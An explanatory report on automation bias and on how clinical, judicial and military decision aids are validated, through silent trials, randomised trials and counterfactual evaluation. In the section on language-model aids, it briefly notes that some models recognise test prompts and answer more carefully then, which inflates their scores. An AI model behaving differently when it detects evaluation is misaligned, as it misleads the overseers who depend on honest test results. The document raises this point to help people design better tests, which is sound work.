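People can also rely too much on an aid because it is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy stayed high than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks a hundred outputs and finds no errors has less reason to check the next one.

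A simple calculation shows what can follow. If a check always catches an error, then:

errors that get through = error rate × share of outputs that nobody checks

Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its operator checks 90% of the outputs. One error per 100 outputs gets through. A better aid is wrong only 2% of the time, but its operator has relaxed and checks 5% of the outputs, so 1.9 errors per 100 get through. The better aid leads to more uncaught errors, although the operator saves a great deal of time.

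Now suppose that a change in the cases it handles raises the better aid's error rate to 10%. The operator checks only five of the next 100 outputs, so 9.5 errors get through on average. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five are correct, so the operator will probably see nothing unusual. The aid's good record was real, but it led the operator to stop collecting the evidence that would show the aid had become less reliable.

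It can still be rational to check a good aid less. If each error does little harm, the time saved may be worth the extra mistakes. The danger is greatest where errors do serious harm and the operator's checks are the only way to notice a decline in the aid's reliability.

Working in a team may do less than one would expect to stop people from following wrong automated cues. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Crews with electronic checklists that included automated cues were more likely to follow wrong cues than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. The cues had partly replaced the conversation in which a second pilot might have noticed the error.

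### Hospitals and the first Epic Sepsis Model

Many institutions seem to have adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model without waiting for independent proof, even though they have more time and expertise than a pilot in a cockpit. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model when researchers published what they called its first independent validation.

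*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

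Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays, and the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 such stays, it would have caught 23 of 70 sepsis cases, missed 47 and raised about 158 false alarms.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Identifying a patient whom doctors are already treating is of little practical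 use.

Later research suggests that the Michigan result does not apply to every hospital. Tuttle and colleagues note that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, so the model matched Epic's claims in some places and did worse than guessing in others. It performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that trusted the fact sheet might have been right, but it could only have known by testing the model on its own patients.

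The 2021 figures are now mostly outdated because they describe the first version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second version is trained on data from each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In the 2026 test, Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, although most of the second version's alerts were still false.

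Hospitals adopted the first version without waiting for public, independent proof, though they did have some evidence. They had Epic's figures, and some may have run tests that they never published. Wong, Otles and colleagues objected to hospitals' reliance on confidential documents that no independent reviewer had checked.

### The Maven Smart System in wartime

Military adoption is harder to judge because armed forces have good reasons to keep test results secret. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used it extensively in the war against Iran. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days this once took.

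Before that war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used the system with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. This is impressive evidence that the system saves labour, but neither it nor the reported speed in Iran shows how often the system identified the right target. A faster process could produce more correct strikes, more mistaken ones, or both.

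Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than doctrine, training and oversight can keep up. Project Maven, the programme from which the system takes its name, went from training algorithms to using them on live video in less than a year. Kreps also describes "shadow" use, in which units adopt commercial tools outside formal channels. In those cases the institution may not know which aids its people rely on.

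Kreps acknowledges that public information about these systems is limited. The Pentagon may have extensive test results for Maven that justify its decision, or its results may not justify it. Outsiders can say only that the public evidence was not enough to justify using Maven.

### Why people and institutions don't wait

Time pressure is probably the most common reason to rely on an aid without checking it. The Army aviators accepted more prompts when they were busy, and Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was modest (0.31), and causation could run in either direction, since complacent use might also create extra work and stress.

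Competition adds to the pressure to use AI. In the same survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it. Armies have more to fear from falling behind, because an enemy that makes decisions faster may strike first. Workers and commanders under this pressure may adopt an aid they still doubt, so adoption is weak evidence of trust.

The form of the output also affects how much people rely on an aid. A chatbot can state a false claim as smoothly as a true one, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible, whereas older machines more often failed obviously. Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment learned the right answer after every trial, but a worker who reads a polished summary of a long document gets no such correction unless they go back to the document.

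Authority can make checking seem unnecessary or even risky. In an opinion essay, Hay argues that a commander who follows their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed an AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Hay does not measure this effect, but the incentive is plausible and would also apply to a doctor who overrides an alert the hospital has approved.

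Sometimes people rely on an unproven aid because the alternative is bad. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, and international guidelines strongly recommend that hospitals screen for it. A hospital with no good screening method might reasonably have tried the first Epic model despite little evidence that it worked, especially since the model came with the records system the hospital already used. That reasoning is much weaker if the aid is no better than guessing for the hospital's patients, or if false alarms take staff away from people who need them.

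Besides an aid's visible errors and people's confidence in their own skill, stress can lead people to misread or dismiss correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Kreps writes that the system misidentified the plane, but also that the operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. If Kahn and colleagues are right, this was a case of people rejecting an aid that was correct.

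### A narrower claim

People give weight to an algorithm's advice before seeing any results, and seeing results makes some people lose confidence in it even when it is the better forecaster. Trust therefore doesn't depend only on evidence of reliability. As an attitude, trust tends to rise and fall with an aid's record when operators see the outcomes quickly and can judge them, but even then they may give visible errors too much weight.

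The claim doesn't extend to reliance or permission. Employees who are wary of AI still use it every day, and a hospital or an army may approve an aid because the need is urgent, the aid is convenient or a rival already has it. Finding out whether operators waited for proof before relying on an aid would require logs of what they did with its output. Finding out whether an institution waited for proof before permitting it would require the test results it had when it approved the aid, which are often confidential.

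## How is an aid tested before anyone acts on its advice?

An institution can find out whether an aid is accurate enough to use by scoring it on past cases, trying it at a new site, simulating the work around it and running it on live cases without showing operators its advice. None of these tests shows what people will do with the advice. To learn that, the institution has to release the aid to a few operators and then, ideally, run a randomised trial comparing people who have it with similar people who don't.

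CHARTwatch, a warning aid at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, went through several of these stages. Every hour it estimates which patients on the general medicine ward are likely to die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its development and release at that one hospital. CONCERN, a similar American aid, went through a test at a second site and a randomised trial, neither of which the paper reports for CHARTwatch.

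No standard sequence of tests exists, even in medicine. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI and found that only 11.4% included validation suited to the aid's intended use. Canadian, American and British regulators have published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, but Pou-Prom and colleagues note that the principles do not specifically mention silent testing.

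### Past cases and new hospitals

The easiest test is to run the aid on records whose outcomes are already known. The CHARTwatch team divided admissions from April 2011 to December 2019 by date, so that the model was trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones. This is stricter than dividing them at random, which hides any change over time because the training and test patients come from the same years.

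The records contained obvious errors, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C. Results that staff entered hours after the prediction was due are harder to spot. A model that uses them can look excellent on past cases and fail on live ones, so the team removed data that would not have existed at the time of each prediction.

Clinicians told the team they could accept about two false alerts for each correct one. The team set the alert threshold so that 40% of flagged patients in the past records had a bad outcome, which meant 1.5 false alerts for each correct one. Bad outcomes included death and moves to intensive care, palliative care or a small unit for sicker patients. If no threshold had caught enough patients while keeping false alerts tolerable, the project should have stopped there. A good result at this stage is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a live aid also has to cope with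 late data and broken connections.

Testing at a new site helps show whether a model has learned about illness or only about one hospital's practices. This matters especially for CONCERN, which estimates risk from how nurses keep records. Worried nurses tend to take extra measurements and write more comments, but nurses elsewhere may document their worries differently. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model at one health system and checking it at another. It reports an average accuracy above 97% in training, which means little when most patients never deteriorate.

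If an aid does no better at a new hospital than the method already in use there, the hospital should reject it or retrain it on local patients. An aid that does well at one new hospital may still do poorly at the next, because accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for the first Epic sepsis model.

### Simulating the work around the aid

An accurate warning doesn't help patients if nobody has time to respond to it. Researchers can study this with a computer simulation of patients' care from arrival to discharge. In one common type, virtual patients arrive, wait for tests and occupy beds, and the program tracks how alerts change their progress. Researchers can vary the alert threshold or the number of staff and see where queues form.

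A simulation has to count the work that alerts create. After a CHARTwatch alert, for example, the hospital expects nurses to measure the patient's vital signs every four hours, or six times a day. On a service with about 84 patients, CHARTwatch sends an average of 2.6 alerts a day, which means up to 16 sets of measurements, some of which nurses would have taken anyway. If a lower threshold produced ten alerts a day, the total could reach 60.

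Such simulations are rare. Lam (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of clinical decision aids had used one. Only 21 studies qualified for the review, and none estimated effects on staff, such as burnout. Simulation may be more common now, because the database search dates from May 2023. It may also be more common among vendors, because the review left out proprietary systems whose makers do not fully disclose how they work.

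A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. If researchers assume that doctors act on 80% of alerts, the simulation can't show that doctors actually ignore most of them. A simulation's clearest result is often negative, because an aid that brings no benefit even with generous assumptions about staffing and response probably isn't worth a live trial.

Developers can also have people try an aid in a simulation. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe sessions in which nurses and doctors tried a working prototype. Such sessions can reveal a confusing screen, but clinicians probably pay more attention to the aid in them than they would at work. In TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center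 points out that people in a simulation have set aside an hour and their pagers aren't going off.

### The silent trial

During a silent trial, clinicians can't see the aid's predictions, but the software should log each one as it is made, along with the time, the input data and the version of the model. Otherwise, someone could fix the model later, rerun it on the same patients and report the better score as if it came from the live test.

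A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children revealed a fault that testing on past cases had not. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys. It predicts which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery and which will recover on their own. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on past images. On 523 kidneys from new patients between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as blocked.

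Without the first silent trial, surgeons would have received a warning about every infant. The main cause was the image format. The team had trained the model on JPEGs, a compressed format, but the new images were PNGs, which store pictures differently. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. After finding the format problem, the team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91.

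Clinicians must not see the output, partly because the ground truth may depend on what they do. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery for it. A surgeon who had seen the model's prediction might have operated because of it, and the prediction would then have counted as correct partly through its own influence. To prevent this, a separate research team recorded the predictions at the time of each visit and collected the decisions about surgery later. It is also safer if whoever judges the outcomes can't see the predictions. Even with full blinding, this ground truth is the surgeons' judgement, so a model could score well by repeating their mistakes.

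The definition of a correct output should be fixed before the trial starts, because a later choice can change the result a great deal. CHARTwatch alerts clinicians that a patient is at high risk of death or intensive care, but the team set the alert threshold using a wider set of bad outcomes. In the silent data, 31% of flagged patients had one of those outcomes, while only 17% died or went to intensive care.

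The table compares the team's target with the results, using the wider set of outcomes throughout.

| | Target set on past cases | Silent trial, January to May 2020 | Live use, August 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had a bad outcome | 40% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Patients with a bad outcome whom the aid rated high risk | no target given | 53% | 56% |

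The hospital launched the aid even though it missed its target in the silent trial. This was defensible, since 2.3 false alerts for each correct one is close to the two that clinicians had said they could accept. But a team that decides what is acceptable after seeing the results can easily justify almost any result, so it should write down beforehand which results would delay or cancel the launch. The silent trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy without staff's actions affecting the result. Once staff act on alerts, a patient they save counts as a false alert, so the live figure of 27.2% may understate how often the aid was right.

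Silent trials can test much more than accuracy. During CHARTwatch's trial, the hospital changed how it measured troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the team had to rescale the new values. The database connections for medications and nurses' notes were also unreliable, so the team removed those inputs without losing accuracy. When COVID-19 arrived, the hospital moved patients between units and created new teams, and the software had to track which patients it covered and who should receive their alerts.

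McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, say a silent trial can also assess data security, fairness to local patients and fit with daily work. Kwong and colleagues found that getting a prediction took less than a minute, and they surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. They also compared the model's errors by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode. The model caught at least 95% of blocked kidneys in every group that had any blocked kidneys. It correctly cleared 60% of unblocked kidneys when the swelling was on the right but only 48% when it was on the left, although the paper reports a figure above 50% for every group. Only 28 patients in that trial had a blocked kidney, so the comparisons could easily have missed a serious weakness in a small group.

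Other teams have used silent trials to prepare for release. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS project reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards to choose the aid's settings and prepare its safety documents. Ordinary cases may not include the hardest ones, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before an aid leaves this stage.

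There is no agreed rule for how long a silent trial should last. The CHARTwatch team planned a four-month trial and extended it by six months because of the pandemic. Pou-Prom and colleagues suggest basing the length on how common the outcome is, how accurate the aid needs to be, how many hospital systems it draws on and which updates are due. A longer trial is more likely to catch a change like the new troponin test, but it keeps correct warnings from staff for longer.

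### What published silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, Nature Health, 2026) identified 891 articles and included 75 silent trials. Nearly all the trials reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the aid's outputs against a ground truth established in the clinic where it ran, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. Few looked closely at how people would interact with the aid or involved the patients and staff it would affect.

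The most serious gap is the missing checks of predictions against what happened to local patients, because those checks are the main reason to run a silent trial. An accuracy score calculated from billing codes or incomplete records may reflect the quality of the record-keeping more than that of the aid. Some of the trials may have included unreported checks, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the aid can't see the results.

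Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) confirms that there are no formal guidelines for silent trials. A review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describes the methods as variable and not yet standardised. McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance, and would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. A requirement without a standard might achieve little, since a hospital could satisfy it by calculating an AUC for a few weeks.

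### Release to a few operators

Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, told TechTarget that staff watch a new tool run in the background for months and then send live alerts to a few physicians. With a tool meant to help diagnose emergency patients, for example, a small group of physician leaders first judges whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

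Testa also describes a problem that a silent run could not have revealed. Clinicians immediately dismissed alerts when they didn't understand how the AI reached its recommendation, and they dismissed fewer once the first screen showed how much weight each factor carried. He gives no figures for the improvement.

St. Michael's first gave CHARTwatch to two of its seven general medicine teams, in August 2020. Over six weeks the hospital extended it to the other teams, then to nurses and the palliative care team. Staff later complained that a few patients were setting off very many alerts, and the team began silencing alerts after a patient's fifth. The aid sent no alerts on 56 of its first 584 days, so clinicians could not have told from silence alone whether the ward was stable or the software had failed. The hospital had prepared emails to warn them if a failure affected the aid.

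A small release can expose this kind of practical problem, but it usually involves too few patients to show whether the aid reduces deaths. The first users may also be unusually keen or unusually good at spotting errors. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes switching on alerts bed by bed or unit by unit, with stopping rules agreed in advance. For instance, a hospital might stop if staff ignore most alerts or if responding to them delays other patients' care.

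### Randomised field trials

Accuracy is only the first step between a warning and a better outcome:

patients helped = patients who will deteriorate × share flagged × share of flags acted on × share helped by that action

In the silent trial, CHARTwatch flagged about 53 of every 100 patients who later had a bad outcome. In its first months of live use, nurses followed the measurement rule after 65% of alerts. If, hypothetically, acting on an alert helped one patient in five, the aid would help about 7 of the 100 at these rates. Of these figures, the silent trial measured only the 53. The 65% is hard to interpret because some of those patients would have had frequent measurements without an alert.

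Measuring the aid's effect therefore requires a comparison with patients whose clinicians did not have it. Many studies of such aids in use compare results before and after the launch, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and anything else that changed in the meantime can then look like an effect of the aid. CHARTwatch's outcome study was stronger. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the researchers also looked at specialist wards that had no alerts. Subtracting the change on those wards removes hospital-wide trends, but not changes specific to general medicine, which took most of the hospital's COVID-19 ward patients.

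Randomisation deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the aid. Researchers can randomise in several ways.

| What chance decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients' alerts appear | Needs the fewest patients | The same clinicians treat both groups and may apply what the alerts taught them to everyone |
| Which clinicians see alerts | Each clinician works in one consistent way | Several clinicians usually share a hospital patient |
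| Which wards or hospitals get the aid | Whole teams can use it as they normally would | Needs more patients, because those on one ward tend to have similar results |
| When each ward or hospital starts (a stepped-wedge trial) | Every site eventually gets the aid | Changes over time can look like effects unless the analysis allows for them |

The CONCERN trial randomised wards, because clinicians move around a hospital and would have carried the score's influence with them. Thirty-seven wards displayed the score and 37 did not. Patients moved too, so Rossetti and colleagues assigned each death or other event to the ward where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This rule is workable but imperfect, since a patient flagged on one ward could die on another that didn't have the score.

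The way a trial counts outcomes can also undo some of the benefit of randomising. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died on the wards with CONCERN, against 0.95% on the wards without it. However, the preprint's survival analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out deaths that followed an unplanned move to intensive care. The risk of such a move was 24.9% higher on the wards with CONCERN, so the counting rule could account for part of the gap in deaths. A comparison of all deaths would show how much.

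Introducing an aid site by site suits hospitals that can't train everyone at once. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* describes a plan to bring such a system to a new ward about every two weeks. Each ward gets three weeks of preparation and two weeks of extra support. Wards still waiting can serve as a comparison for those that have started. The order was based on practical and safety considerations, so if the best-prepared wards went first, their better results might reflect their preparation rather than the system. Choosing the order at random would have removed that doubt.

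Randomised trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials first to help decide which models should go on to a randomised trial. A randomised trial should stop early if patients with the aid are clearly doing worse. If a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit finds none, the hospital has little reason to keep the aid, however accurate its predictions are.

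### Aids built on language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, need extra checks because they usually choose each word partly at random from the likely options, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose two aids each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. One is always wrong about the same tenth of cases, and the other has a 10% chance of error each time it answers. Testers who ask each question once can't tell the two apart. If they ask twice, the first aid always repeats its answer, while the second contradicts itself in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Asking again would help an operator catch the second aid's errors but not the first's.

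An aid's advice can also depend on how a case is worded. A doctor might write "chest pain since breakfast" or "three hours of chest discomfort" about the same patient and get different advice. Testers can describe each case in several realistic ways and count how often the recommendation changes. A silent trial of a chatbot supplies few of these wordings, because doctors have to type the questions and few will do so if they never see the answers. The questions that clinicians ask during a small release are a better source.

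Some language models can also recognise that a prompt probably comes from a test. If a model answers more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will be too high. An invented case with one neat question is probably easier to recognise as a test than a real patient's untidy record, so tests should use inputs that look like those in daily work. A silent trial already does this for any aid that reads live records.

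Some of these systems can also take actions, such as ordering a test. For these, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent run, then a pilot in which a person approves the system's actions, its access is limited, and staff have a tested way to work without the system. The hospital should consider validating the system again even if only the model's written instructions change.

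## How can a recommendation be checked when no right answer is known?

Testers can check parts of a recommendation even when they can't know the best choice. They can reject plans that are physically impossible, ask experts to compare the rest, and use past decisions or simulations to estimate how another choice would have turned out. This is harder than checking a forecast, because forecasters learn within days where a hurricane went, while a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how another would have worked for that patient.

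Even the outcome of the chosen action is weak evidence about the choice. Suppose patients survive one operation 90% of the time and the alternative 70%. A surgeon who always picks the first will still lose about one patient in ten, and those deaths don't make the choice wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, warns against scoring decisions by their outcomes because outcomes usually depend on events the decision-maker can't control. Luck averages out over hundreds of similar operations, but not over a single military campaign.

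### Outcomes that nobody observes

At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. The court later learns whether people released without payment came back, but not whether those required to pay bail would have come back without it. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges don't choose at random whom to release without payment, so an aid's accuracy for those people may not hold for the others.

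D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right. When the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. A lender can therefore use these records to test whether an aid spots bad borrowers among the people its officers approved. The records can't show whether the aid finds good borrowers whom the officers turned away, which may be the main reason to buy it.

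Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues faced this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which studied the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrested people's risk from their age and criminal history. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of the cases. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, the judge and the tool disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, so the researchers could see how that person behaved. In the other 89, the judge required bail from someone the tool would have released, and the researchers could not know whether the judge or the tool was right.

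The trial still allowed them to measure whether the advice changed the judge's error rate. The invented figures below show how.

| Per 100 cases | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 56 | 62 |
| Released and missed court | 14 | 12 |
| Required to pay bail | 30 | 26 |

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without advice, so about the same number of people per 100 cases in each group, N, would return to court if released. The judge wrongly required bail from N − 56 of them when deciding alone and from N − 62 when given advice. N is unknown, but it cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other, so the advice prevented six of these mistakes. It also prevented two mistaken releases, for a total of eight fewer errors. The calculation assumes that the advice affects arrested people only through the judge's decision.

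In the real trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Judging the tool on its own was harder, because each of the 89 unknown cases could count for or against it. If researchers compared it only with the unaided judge and counted both kinds of error equally, the difference in error rates would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by combining both halves of the trial, and found that always following the tool would have led to more errors about missed court dates and new violent crime than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without advice. The tool tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

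### Rules and expert panels

A recommendation that breaks a known safety limit is wrong whatever the outcome would have been. Examples are a plan to fly an aircraft 2,300 km without refuelling when it can fly only 2,000 km with a safe fuel reserve, and a prescription above the safe dose for a child's weight. A computer can check thousands of recommendations against such limits, and testers can report the share that pass without knowing the best recommendation in each case.

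Checking a recommendation against written rules catches only the mistakes those rules cover. An aid's plan may stay within every limit on fuel and range and still use a weapon that doesn't work in cloud. A plan can also satisfy every rule and be pointless, like an airstrike on a bridge the enemy no longer uses.

Experts can judge qualities of a recommendation that rules don't cover. In a blinded panel, they compare the aid's recommendations with people's without knowing which are which. The organisers should put all the recommendations in the same format, because layout can reveal which ones came from the aid. They should also hide what happened afterwards, so that experts don't mark down a sensible decision that ended badly. Each expert should give a mark before the group discusses the case, or the most senior member may sway the rest.

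Experts will still disagree, and the amount of disagreement limits what a panel can show. If two experts each approved 80% of plans at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so 70% agreement on a panel like this would be barely above chance. Ordinary people also differ on fairly simple choices. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) put each of 100 questions with two possible answers to about 21 people. On a quarter of the questions, the more popular answer won two-thirds of the votes or less. A tester who treated the majority's choice as correct on those questions would penalise an aid for giving an answer that at least a third of people chose.

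Experts can also guess at outcomes that nobody observed. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring an aid against the outcomes of patients for whom these are certain, and separately against experts' guesses for the rest. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible because the second measures agreement with expert opinion, which may be too pessimistic about some patients.

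Answer keys can be wrong even where a right answer exists. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems for comparing AI models, with automatic tests that accept or reject each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because the audit covered only about a quarter of it. When an aid disagrees with the key, testers should therefore examine both. They should also examine some cases where the two agree, because a faulty key can mark an aid's wrong answer as correct.

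### Replays and past decisions

In a replay, testers give the aid the information people had in a past case and compare its recommendation with what those people did. Replays require few resources and show how often and where the aid would have changed a decision. They also expose rule violations. But when the aid recommends something different, the past outcome doesn't show how its recommendation would have worked.

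With many similar cases, testers can estimate that by giving more weight to the occasions when someone happened to do what the aid would have recommended. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the chance that the decision-maker would choose a given action in a given kind of case:

estimated value of the aid's advice = (1 / number of cases) × sum of (outcome / propensity of the action taken)

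The sum includes only cases where the action taken matches the aid's recommendation. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 25% of patients with a mild infection and 75% of those with a severe one, and an aid recommends it for everyone. Recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0.

| Patient | Infection | Doctor's choice | Propensity | Recovered? | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Drug | 0.25 | Yes | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |
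| 2, 3 and 4 | Mild | No drug | 0.75 | Not used | 0 |
| 5 | Severe | Drug | 0.75 | Yes | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 |
| 6 and 7 | Severe | Drug | 0.75 | No | 0 |
| 8 | Severe | No drug | 0.25 | Not used | 0 |

The sum is 5.33, and dividing it by eight patients gives an estimated recovery rate of 67%. Two of the four patients who took the drug recovered, so a simple average gives 50%. That is too low because three of those four had severe infections, compared with half of all the patients. The weighting corrects this by counting patient 1 four times, once for each mild case.

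This also makes the estimate sensitive to a single patient's outcome. If patient 1 had not recovered, the estimate would have fallen from 67% to 17%. The rarer an action was in the past, the more the estimate depends on a few patients. If doctors never gave the drug to mild patients, the propensity would be zero and the method could not estimate the drug's effect on them.

Experts who agree with each other can cause this problem because they leave few cases in which someone decided differently. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if the records contain everything that mattered. It proposes using the experts' consistent decisions to help fill in the missing labels. That is reasonable if the experts are consistently right, but a test built this way can't reveal a mistake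 they all make.

Missing information is just as serious. A doctor may have given patient 1 the drug because he looked strong enough to tolerate it, a reason the records don't show. His recovery would then make the drug look better than it is for other mild patients. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that bail records have the same weakness, because a judge may see things in court that the algorithm never receives. *Triage Score* (2026) presents a way to estimate the value of decision rules that nobody has used, but it also assumes that the data capture what influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that each relevant action had some chance of being chosen.

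Military plans rarely meet these conditions, because each situation is nearly unique and a plan has many parts. If a plan has ten steps and a human staff would have matched the aid on each step half the time, the whole plan would match about once in a thousand cases (0.5¹⁰). A log of past operations would therefore contain almost no matching plans to weight.

Exercises and simulations can help because testers can try the plan that a commander would have rejected. But they have to run each plan many times. Suppose one plan would succeed 70% of the time and another 50%. After a single run of each, the better plan would look better only 35% of the time, look worse 15% of the time, and tie the other 50%. More runs reduce the role of luck, but they can't correct a simulated enemy that behaves unrealistically.

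### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force tested AI planning aids in 2025 in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Six companies and a military software team built the tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with human battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons. In the first exercise, the tools' errors were "on par with human error", according to an Air Force colonel quoted by Breaking Defense. The most frequently cited figures come from the second and third exercises.

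| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Plan a sequence of actions that achieves a commander's aim |
| Time, AI | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Published quality result | Software accuracy "on par" with people | 97% of plans viable for the best system, 48% for people |

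Henley wrote the official account of DASH-2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, for the public affairs office of the wing whose squadron hosted the exercise. She reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Developers had two weeks to build the tools. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

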